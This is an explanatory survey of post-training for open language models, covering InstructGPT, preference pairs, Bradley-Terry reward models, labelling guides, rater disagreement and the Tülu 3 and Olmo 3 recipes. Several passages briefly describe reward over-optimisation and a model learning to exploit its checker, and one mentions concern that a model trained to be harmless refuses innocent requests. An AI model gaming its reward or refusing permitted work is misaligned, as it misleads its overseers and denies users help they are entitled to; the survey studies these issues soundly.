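# Preference Data and Measures of Quality in the Post-Training of Open Language Models

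## What post-training is and why it needs stand-ins for quality

A large language model is first trained to continue text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by adding one token at a time. Developers call a model with only this training a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers requests, and it turns a base model into an assistant like ChatGPT. Most post-training uses example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Nobody has found a formula for a good answer, so developers use these judgements as a stand-in for one, which causes much of the difficulty in the field.

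### What a base model does with a request

An early GPT model responded to the request "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it added "The small dog crossed the road." In *Post-training*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use these failures to show the limits of next-word prediction. O'Connor (2025) opens his lecture slides, *Instructions and Alignment*, with the same examples.

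Neither output is a malfunction. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". A web page that contains one such request may well be a list of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version of GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, produced three more story assignments.

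Newer base models are more flexible but still show this tendency. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares two continuations of "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training that base model, names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

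Both models had the fact. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes post-training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. On this view, post-training mostly changes which of many possible continuations a model produces. Lambert still considers it an open question whether the much longer reinforcement-learning runs of recent years also teach new abilities. In either case, someone has to decide which continuations are good.

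### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT by post-training GPT-3, and most later post-training has been modeled on its procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

The contractors began by writing example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They had made up some of the prompts themselves, and OpenAI's customers had typed others into its test interface. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers. This training, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is enough on its own to get a model to respond to a prompt as a request.

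OpenAI next collected comparisons. Its models generated several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine of the answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Lambert gives an example with two replies to the moon-landing request. In one, the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969"; the other begins "People built a special rocket to go to the moon." Both are accurate, but most people would choose the second for a six-year-old.

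"Chosen" is a relative label: it records only that a person ranked one answer above the other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and the pair can still be useful for training.

OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons. A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number instead of the next word. The number is supposed to be higher for answers the contractors would prefer.

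The last step was reinforcement learning. The SFT model generated answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm known as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No person reads the answers inside this loop. That makes it cheap, and it also means that the language model can drift towards text that scores well for reasons no contractor would endorse, a failure known as over-optimisation. OpenAI's remedy was to charge for drifting. For each answer, the quantity that training pushes up is

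score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the SFT model)

where β sets the price. If the new model is twice as likely as the SFT model to produce some answer, that answer loses 0.69β from its score. (OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, for a reason that comes up below.)

The comparison and reinforcement steps can repeat, with contractors ranking answers from the newest model each time. Such data is called on-policy, "policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training. Strictly, on-policy answers must come from the very latest version of the model, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models. On-policy data is useful because models differ in how they write and in how they go wrong, so comparisons between another model's answers may contain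 few examples of the mistakes that the model in training makes. Most of OpenAI's comparisons came from its SFT models, with a smaller share from models that had already gone through PPO.

The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, give or take three points. That share is called a win rate, and it is still the figure developers quote most often for this kind of comparison. The win rate fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt to get it to follow instructions. The contractors preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

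People preferred the model's answers after PPO to GPT-3's, but the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing the original training text back in recovered much of the loss, though the model still lagged on two of the reading tests and on translation.

Developers have since replaced nearly every part of this procedure. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* covers the changes up to mid-2026, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Using judgements in place of a definition of quality is older than any of these parts, and the practice has continued even as several of them were replaced.

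### Turning comparisons into a score

A contractor's ranking contains no numbers, and the reward model has to produce one. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out for language models. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength, written as a score s, and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Then

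P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half.

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, the formula gives 1 ÷ 1.45, or about a 69% chance that a person picks A over B.

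In training, the developer works backwards from the answer the person chose, adjusting the reward model until its scores make that choice likely. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the person picked A and 1.17 if the person picked B, so picking B leads to a larger adjustment. Over tens of thousands of prompts, the scores settle where they best fit all the recorded choices.

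The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 69%. A reward of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't be meaningfully compared with a score from another reward model. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. The theoretical justification is a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they obey a few axioms. According to the slides of *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, essentially none of the axioms holds in real labelling. Preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, have several dimensions, and can be circular in complicated cases. Circular preferences are the clearest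 problem. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those choices, and the reward model will learn a compromise that misstates at least one of them. Lambert still considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well, but that is a claim about practice, which the theorem does little to support.

### Why nobody trains on quality itself

Training needs a quantity to increase or decrease. Next-word prediction has an obvious one because the next word in the document is known, but there is no comparable quantity for whether an answer is good for the person who asked. Lambert argues for preference data because no one can write a loss function for what people want from an answer, and because both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Before applying this idea to chatbots, researchers used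 human comparisons to train simulated robots. Lambert gives the example of a backflip, where a viewer can pick the better of two attempts at a glance but would struggle to specify one in code.

Some requests avoid this problem because a program can check the response. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model. But the checks cover only the final answer or the test results, so a correct answer with a muddled explanation still passes. Many other requests have no checkable answer. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified.

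For the rest, developers optimise or report proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the quality they care about. The two most common are helpfulness, meaning how well a rater thinks an answer serves the request, and instruction following, meaning whether the answer does what the prompt asked. Each label covers four different things: what the user needs, what a rater prefers, what a reward model predicts, and what a benchmark (a fixed test with a scoring rule) reports. In their work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured some of the gaps between these and openly acknowledged others.

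The contractors who rated answers had to guess from each prompt what the user wanted, without knowing where the answer would be used. They also followed OpenAI's labelling instructions, so their choices reflected the researchers' views as well as their own. During training they put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. Two contractors from the training group agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, yet to save money OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

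The reward model matched the choices of contractors whose data it had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors it had never seen 69.6% of the time. Contractors agreed with each other at about the same rate, so the model probably could not have predicted single labels much better. But it still predicted the wrong label for more than a quarter of pairs, and reinforcement learning treats every score as correct.

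Benchmarks are a different measure of quality, and a model can do very well on them while being mediocre at most of what users ask for. OpenAI trained two more versions of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are large public collections of academic language tasks, using roughly a million examples for each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this is because academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

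A flaw in the labelling instructions can pass through the labels and the reward model into the finished model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and mentioned the pumpkin's destruction as one of several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions partly caused this. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so the contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. Each step was reasonable, but the result was a worse answer. This explanation is a guess, since nobody retrained the model with different instructions to test it. OpenAI could make the guess because it had the instructions, the labels and the reward model.

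### Open weights and open recipes

The FLAN and T0 collections were public, but for InstructGPT OpenAI published the labelling instructions without the labels or the rest of the data. Yizhong Wang and colleagues complained in a 2022 paper, which O'Connor reproduces in his slides, that companies had released so little data that the role of supervised examples in these models remained understudied.

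Many developers now publish more than OpenAI did then, but "open" can mean two different things. A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters and run it. An open recipe is a post-training procedure that its developer has published with the data, code and settings. Llama 3.1 has open weights and came with a long technical report, but its post-training data was not released. Ai2 published the recipe for Tülu 3.

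An outsider who has only a model's weights can prompt the model, run it on any benchmark and train it further. This is enough to check a reported score, but not to find out why it is high. The benchmark's questions may have been in the training data, the raters may have favoured longer answers, or a gain may have come from better examples rather than a new algorithm. An open recipe lets outsiders test these explanations by searching the data for the test questions, counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one, or retraining with a single ingredient changed. Anyone who wants to know whether a helpfulness score reflects quality or some quirk of the raters needs these checks.

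Open recipes also have limits. Retraining takes a lot of compute. According to Lambert, the reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter Ai2 model, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and it is one of the few fully open runs at large scale. The recipes are also complex. In the Interconnects conversation, both researchers, who had worked on such recipes at Ai2, agreed that even a fully documented one is hard to modify and study. The most awkward gap is in human preference data. As of 2026, Lambert reports, no open model has come with both the full data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human comparisons are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, and many teams use no human data and rely instead on judgements from other models or a reward model trained by someone else. Outsiders are therefore least able to inspect how well raters' choices match what users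 need, even in projects that publish nearly everything else.

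## Deciding what counts as a better answer

Before a rater can mark one answer as chosen and another as rejected, someone has to decide what the rater should look for. Developers usually record that decision in a labelling guide, which explains which qualities matter and what to do when they conflict. Open projects have made this decision so differently that one project's dataset can favour an answer that another's would reject.

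### Four definitions of a good answer

The best-known definition comes from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task "as concisely and efficiently as possible", asks for details it needs, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and doesn't overstate its abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

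Askell and colleagues admitted that these criteria are ambiguous and sometimes conflict, and they left responsibility for the details with whoever deploys a model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also calls the definitions loose. It adds that in this account human interests are what ultimately matters, and honesty counts mainly because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to do harm.

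When Anthropic collected preference data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This kept the researchers' views out of the labels, but nobody can tell which standard a given worker applied.

For InstructGPT, by contrast, OpenAI wrote detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues reprint an excerpt from the guide for the final evaluation, which defines a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention. This includes answering the question the user meant to ask, not rambling, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. OpenAI replaced "honest" with "truthful" because honesty depends on what a model believes, which the researchers could not determine. Harm included damage to property and the environment as well as to people.

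The guide also had a rule for conflicts between these criteria, a question Askell and colleagues had left open. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness. A rater could reverse that order only if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medical advice or loan applications.

During training, helpfulness had come first. Putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and Ouyang and colleagues worried that it might then refuse innocent ones too. The priority on helpfulness fits a known fault of InstructGPT, which produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size when prompted to be as biased as possible.

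*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score answers. The paper divided quality into instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and left out harmlessness. Truthfulness here means keeping to the facts and the prompt, and honesty means admitting uncertainty, so together they roughly cover what Askell and colleagues called honesty. GPT-4 scored each aspect from 1 to 5, and Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores to train a reward model.

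Averaging the scores also settles conflicts between criteria, but differently from OpenAI's evaluation guide. An answer that scores 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else averages 4, the same as an answer that scores 4 throughout. Under that guide, the second answer should normally win.

These categories are easy to confuse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a later project that reuses UltraFeedback's prompts, puts the text about admitting uncertainty under "truthfulness" and the text about keeping to the facts under "honesty". The mistake may be only in the paper's appendix. It would also be harmless in this project, which picks one of these texts at random to vary the answers, but it would have changed the labels if it had been in a rating guide.

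Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) complained that researchers had stopped asking what makes an answer helpful and settled for whatever raters prefer. For *HelpSteer*, a dataset from Nvidia, they asked people to score answers from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two scores describe an answer rather than judge its quality, so one written in a lawyer's professional language gets 4 for complexity whether or not the user is a lawyer. In one example from the raters' guide, the user asks for a two-sentence summary and the answer only copies the opening sentence of the text. It gets 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness.

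Separate scores make it possible to work out what raters meant by "helpful". In HelpSteer, the other four scores together accounted for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness had the strongest correlation with it (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), followed by coherence (0.63), with verbosity (0.26) and complexity (0.24) far behind. In the successor dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected with much the same guide, the figure for correctness rose to 0.94 and the one for coherence fell to 0.50. Newer models had written most of the answers, and nearly all of those were coherent, so coherence no longer separated good from bad. In practice "helpful" had moved closer to "correct", although the definition had barely changed. (The same people gave all five scores, so a general impression of an answer may have coloured each of them.)

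### One question, two winners

One user in UltraFeedback asked "what's the general consensus best time to take vitamin D supplements". GPT-4 answered in about 100 words. It recommended taking them with a meal containing healthy fats, mentioned that morning might be better than night, and referred the user to a healthcare provider. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote well over twice as much, with a greeting, four numbered points, a warning about taking too much, and two reminders to consult a professional.

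As the rater, GPT-4 gave the Llama answer 5 for instruction following. It gave its own answer 4, on the grounds that the answer could have included more detail about the factors that affect timing. A two-sentence answer from Falcon-40B got 3, largely for the same reason. So for instruction following, the long answer is chosen and the shorter one rejected.

The definition by Askell and colleagues, by contrast, favours the shorter answer. The user asked for the consensus, and both answers include its most useful part, which is to take the supplement with food, but the shorter one gives this advice much sooner. OpenAI's guide also favours the shorter answer because it treats overlong answers as unhelpful. A HelpSteer rater would have recorded the length under verbosity, which doesn't count for or against the answer.

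This is an interpretation, since nobody gave these answers to raters using the other guides. A rater could reasonably decide that the user would welcome more detail. UltraFeedback's final score also averages in three other aspects, so the long answer may not have won overall. Still, a model trained on thousands of pairs labelled this way could learn that more detail is better, while one trained on pairs labelled using Anthropic's wording could learn to stop sooner.

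### What a single score assumes

Whatever the guide, most recipes eventually reduce each answer to one number. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the usual justification for this, concerns choices among options, including gambles. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
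- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third option is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if they assigned each option a utility and picked the gamble with the highest average utility.

Raters compare finished answers rather than gambles over answers, so their labels can't show whether their preferences satisfy continuity or independence. Training relies on both conditions anyway, because a language model's answers are partly random and reinforcement learning raises the average score over the answers it might give. Maximising that average is justified only if the scores behave like utilities.

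Transitivity can fail even for a careful rater who has to press several dimensions into one judgement. Suppose a rater scores three answers from 1 to 3 on three criteria:

| Answer | Helpful | Truthful | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A rater who always picks the answer that wins on more criteria can prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. This happens if B beats A on truth and brevity, C beats B on helpfulness and brevity, and A beats C on helpfulness and truth. With one label for each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when all three answers have the same score, so the reward model would learn no preference among them even though the rater had a definite reason for every choice. Adding up each answer's points across the criteria avoids the circle, but it assumes that a point of truth is worth exactly as much as a point of brevity.

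Preferences also keep changing after labelling ends, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, but developers may train many times on a label they collected once. The labelling standard can change too. OpenAI amended its instructions during the InstructGPT project, so labels from different periods don't all follow the same version.

The way raters are asked to compare answers also affects the data. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater who saw no difference still had to choose one answer. OpenAI allowed ties but left them out of the reward model's training data. In both cases, the training data doesn't show when a person found two answers equally good.

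### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, in a 2023 paper on the history and risks of reinforcement learning from human feedback that Lambert summarises in *Lecture 8*, argue that the problem starts earlier, when people confuse costs, rewards and preferences. Costs, a concept from control engineering, are physical and measurable, like the fuel a rocket burns, and an engineer often knows the lowest achievable value. Reward is a concept from psychology, and in reinforcement learning it is the number an algorithm maximises, such as 1 for winning a game of Go. A preference is how a person compares two or more options, which is unstable and may not be a number.

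Treating preferences as rewards let researchers use existing algorithms. But the mathematical guarantees for those algorithms assume one fixed reward that is known exactly, and a reward model is a noisy estimate that changes whenever someone retrains it. The reward model is also trained to predict which answer a rater picked but used to improve another model, which is a slightly different task.

Lambert regards this substitution as the root of many biases in preference data. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how much damage to expect. Most deep learning works without strong guarantees, so the lack of them doesn't by itself show that the method fails.

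Another objection is that labels may not record what the labellers prefer. In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen criticised the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. He argued that people also choose for other reasons, such as obligation. Labellers often do this. A contractor who marked down the more helpful of two answers because OpenAI's guide put truthfulness first was following a rule, but the label looks the same as one that reflects the contractor's own taste. The economist Albert Hirschman added in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a flattering answer but wish they didn't.

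### When raters disagree

With several raters, majority voting can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. The columns of the table above can stand for three people instead of three criteria. Two of them then prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these requirements: it works for any set of rankings, it ranks A above B when everyone does, its ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person's preferences always decide the result. Ratings such as HelpSteer's contain more information than rankings, and a developer can average them, but averaging assumes that one rater's 3 means the same as another's.

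Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, including Lambert, argue in a 2024 position paper that developers should draw on social choice, the field that studies how to combine individual preferences. The field asks whose preferences count and what to do when raters disagree, questions that a developer has already answered by taking a majority vote or averaging the labels.

OpenAI relied on the preferences of a narrow group, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. It chose contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, and it used prompts from customers admitted from a waitlist that began with its employees. Ouyang and colleagues write that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once, and suggest that raters from a minority group might deserve more weight when the text affects that group.

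Nvidia mostly filtered out disagreement among raters. For HelpSteer2, up to five people rated each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. Their vendor removed the ratings of people who consistently disagreed with others, and Nvidia then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Together, the filters removed roughly half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, as measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

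Part of that rise came from clearer instructions, which is a real improvement. Another part is automatic, because keeping the three closest of five ratings raises agreement even if nobody judges better. Wang and colleagues concede that some of the differences reflect individual preference and not misunderstanding, but the filter drops outlying ratings regardless of the cause.

A few raters per answer also can't show how a wider group would divide. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. A single rater would pick B 40% of the time, a majority of three about 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15% of the time. Even with 25 raters, a label that records only the winning answer doesn't show that 40% of people disagreed.

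In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto, from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, giving another 12,500 judgements. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. For some pairs, their judgements were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

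The researchers then compared the average human judgements with scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four LLM judges (language models that rate answers in place of a person). The scores tracked the human averages less closely where people disagreed most and where the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are built on the assumption that people agree about quality, and so score one answer higher where people on average find several equally good.

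Some of that drop would appear with any imperfect judge, because when all the answers in a group have nearly the same average rating, small errors are enough to change their order and lower the correlation. A fairer baseline than the correlation over the full set would be how well half of the raters predict the other half on the same answers. The human data don't have this problem, and they show directly that open-ended prompts often have no single better answer for a reward model to find.

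### Whether a rough score is good enough

The practical reply is that a rough score works. OpenAI trained InstructGPT using a single score for each answer, and several qualities improved together. It followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Cui and colleagues found that, with the same additional training data, a reward model using their averaged aspect scores predicted human choices 71.0% of the time across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for one using a single overall rating. This small difference may not come from the aspects at all, because GPT-4 rated four answers side by side for the aspect scores but one at a time for the overall rating.

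Other evidence for the reply is partly circular. Nvidia's largest reward model, trained on only about 10,000 pairs, scored 92.0% on RewardBench, then the highest score on its leaderboard. But RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the answer already marked as chosen, and Lambert calls such accuracy a "proxy for a proxy". The figure for made-up information is more persuasive because raters could check an answer against the text in front of them.

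Both sides can be right about different pairs of answers. A rough score is adequate when one answer is plainly better, as was often the case when GPT-3 continued a request with more requests. It helps much less when both answers are competent and people disagree about which is better. Better models probably produce fewer of the easy pairs. In HelpSteer2, the average answer already scored 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. The case for rough scores was therefore strongest in the early days of post-training, and their success then is weaker evidence that they work for choosing between two good answers now.

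A middle course is to keep the dimensions separate for longer. The reward models for HelpSteer2 return five scores instead of one. For the first HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues trained a language model that takes the desired scores as part of its input. Raising the verbosity setting increased the average length of its answers from 422 to 1,125 characters. Such a model can give a manager and an engineer different answers to the same question, although someone still has to choose the default.

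### Writing the standard down

A developer can write a standard and judge answers against it instead of inferring one from thousands of choices. OpenAI published such a document, the Model Spec, in 2024 to describe how its models should behave. A written specification can state which consideration takes priority in a conflict, and people can debate its clauses in a way they can't debate a reward model's weights.

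Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this approach a philosophical basis in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, that some values can't be placed on a common scale, and that utility theory doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards.

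The InstructGPT guide already moved slightly in this direction. For borderline cases, it asked raters which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. Raters were still giving a preference, but one that depended on an idea of what a good assistant does.

A specification doesn't remove the earlier problems. The people negotiating it will disagree and need some way to settle on a text, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Raters also have to interpret the finished text. OpenAI's guide ends its discussion of trade-offs by telling them to use their best judgement.

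Publishing a specification doesn't show that a model follows it. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that outsiders can't trace the path from the Model Spec through the training data to the model's behaviour, because companies keep the data private. HelpSteer comes with its guide and ratings, so anyone can reread a sample of answers and check whether the scores match the written definitions. Finding out whether a model has learned those definitions requires training one on the data and testing it.

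## Choosing the training stages and the instruction data

A developer who has defined "better" in a labelling guide still has to choose how to train the model. Since 2023, open projects have published enough of their recipes to compare the options. The number of training stages has grown from one to three or more, and the instruction data from about 50,000 examples to more than two million.

### From one stage to three

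Alpaca and Vicuna, two academic projects from early 2023, used instruction tuning alone. For Alpaca, a Stanford team had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 requests with answers, then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to reproduce the answers. The Vicuna team used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Instruction tuning alone is the cheapest option, but its training data contains only answers to copy, with none marked as worse than another.

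Zephyr, from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from Ai2, followed in late 2023. Both added a second stage, DPO, which was inexpensive because it used existing preference pairs from UltraFeedback. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) reports that these models did well on chat tests but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions.

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024 to close those gaps. The recipe starts from Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and has three stages: SFT, DPO and RLVR. Ai2 then applied it to its own OLMo 2 models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the team concentrated on permissively licensed data and extended the RLVR stage.

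Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model released in 2025, without reinforcement learning. It put more work into mid-training (further next-word training on selected data) and finished with a variant of DPO. Pluralis' company blog post *From Base to Reasoning Model* lists mid-training, SFT and preference optimisation as the typical stages of such recipes.

Ai2's Olmo 3, from late 2025, splits into three branches. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model, which answers directly because everyday requests for advice or facts rarely need that much reasoning. Each branch has its own data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch starts from the Think branch's SFT model instead of the base model. In a trial at 7 billion parameters, this change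 raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, and the answers stayed short. The third branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model so that researchers can study that step by itself. Olmo 3.1 Think is the 32-billion-parameter Think model after a longer run of reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Stages | Post-training data | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | SFT | 52,000 examples | Data, code |
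| Vicuna | SFT | About 70,000 conversations | Model, code |
| Zephyr | SFT, DPO | About 200,000 dialogues, 60,000 pairs | Model, data, code |
| Tülu 2 | SFT, DPO | About 326,000 examples, 60,000 pairs | Model, data, code |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,344 examples, about 354,000 pairs, 30,000 checkable prompts | Model after each stage, data, code, tests |
| SmolLM3 | Mid-training, SFT, DPO variant | 1.8 billion tokens for SFT | Model, data, code |
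| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 2.27 million examples, 200,000 pairs, 105,000 prompts | All of the above, plus pretraining data and logs |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 2.15 million examples, 260,000 pairs, 172,000 prompts | As for Think |

The releases listed in the last column affect what outsiders can find out. The Vicuna team never released its exact conversations, so later projects mostly used a copy that others had assembled. With Tülu 3, anyone can test the model after each stage and see what that stage changed. But its base model came from Meta, which did not publish the pretraining data. To trace a behaviour back to the pretraining data, a researcher needs a fully open model such as Olmo 3, whose developers released that data too.

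### How the RLVR stage works

In RLVR, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program checks each answer and gives it a reward. Olmo 3 uses a version of an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

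If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups during training. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, they also generated eight answers to each prompt with the DPO model before training and dropped the prompts with six or more correct answers.

Programs check instruction following for Olmo 3, as well as maths and code. For instruction following, an answer scores 1 if it meets every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise.

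No such program exists for general chat, so the team used Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as an LLM judge to score answers from 0 to 1. Chat prompts made up about 20% of the reinforcement-learning data for Think and 29% for Instruct. The last stage of Olmo 3's training is therefore only partly "verifiable", since for many prompts it still optimises the judge's scores.

The team included chat because training on instruction-following prompts alone raised the score on IFEval (a test of constraints that a program can check) but lowered the score on AlpacaEval (a test in which an LLM judge compares chat answers). Training on the full mixture raised the IFEval score about as much without lowering the AlpacaEval score. The mixture also earned lower rewards during training than single-subject runs did, but the resulting model did at least as well on the tests, so a high training reward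 can mean that the model has learned to exploit the checker.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning included a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, and Ettinger and colleagues report that this did not lead to over-optimisation. That is more plausible for rewards from a maths checker than for rewards from a chat judge, because a model has more ways to raise its score with a chat judge.

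Reinforcement learning is slow mainly because the model has to write the answers it is trained on. Olmo 3 Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines wrote answers while eight updated the model, and those eight spent three quarters of their time waiting. With better software, a repeat of a training run for the 7-billion-parameter model took six days instead of about 15.

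### Where instruction data comes from

Instruction tuning needs prompts and answers, and either can come from people or from other models. OpenAssistant is a set of conversations written by volunteers. No Robots has 9,500 examples written by skilled annotators, and LIMA, a 2023 project at Meta, used 1,000 examples, most of them from community forums. These sets are small because good writing takes time. Lambert and colleagues used all of No Robots and 7,132 prompts from OpenAssistant, which together make up less than 2% of Tülu 3's instruction data.

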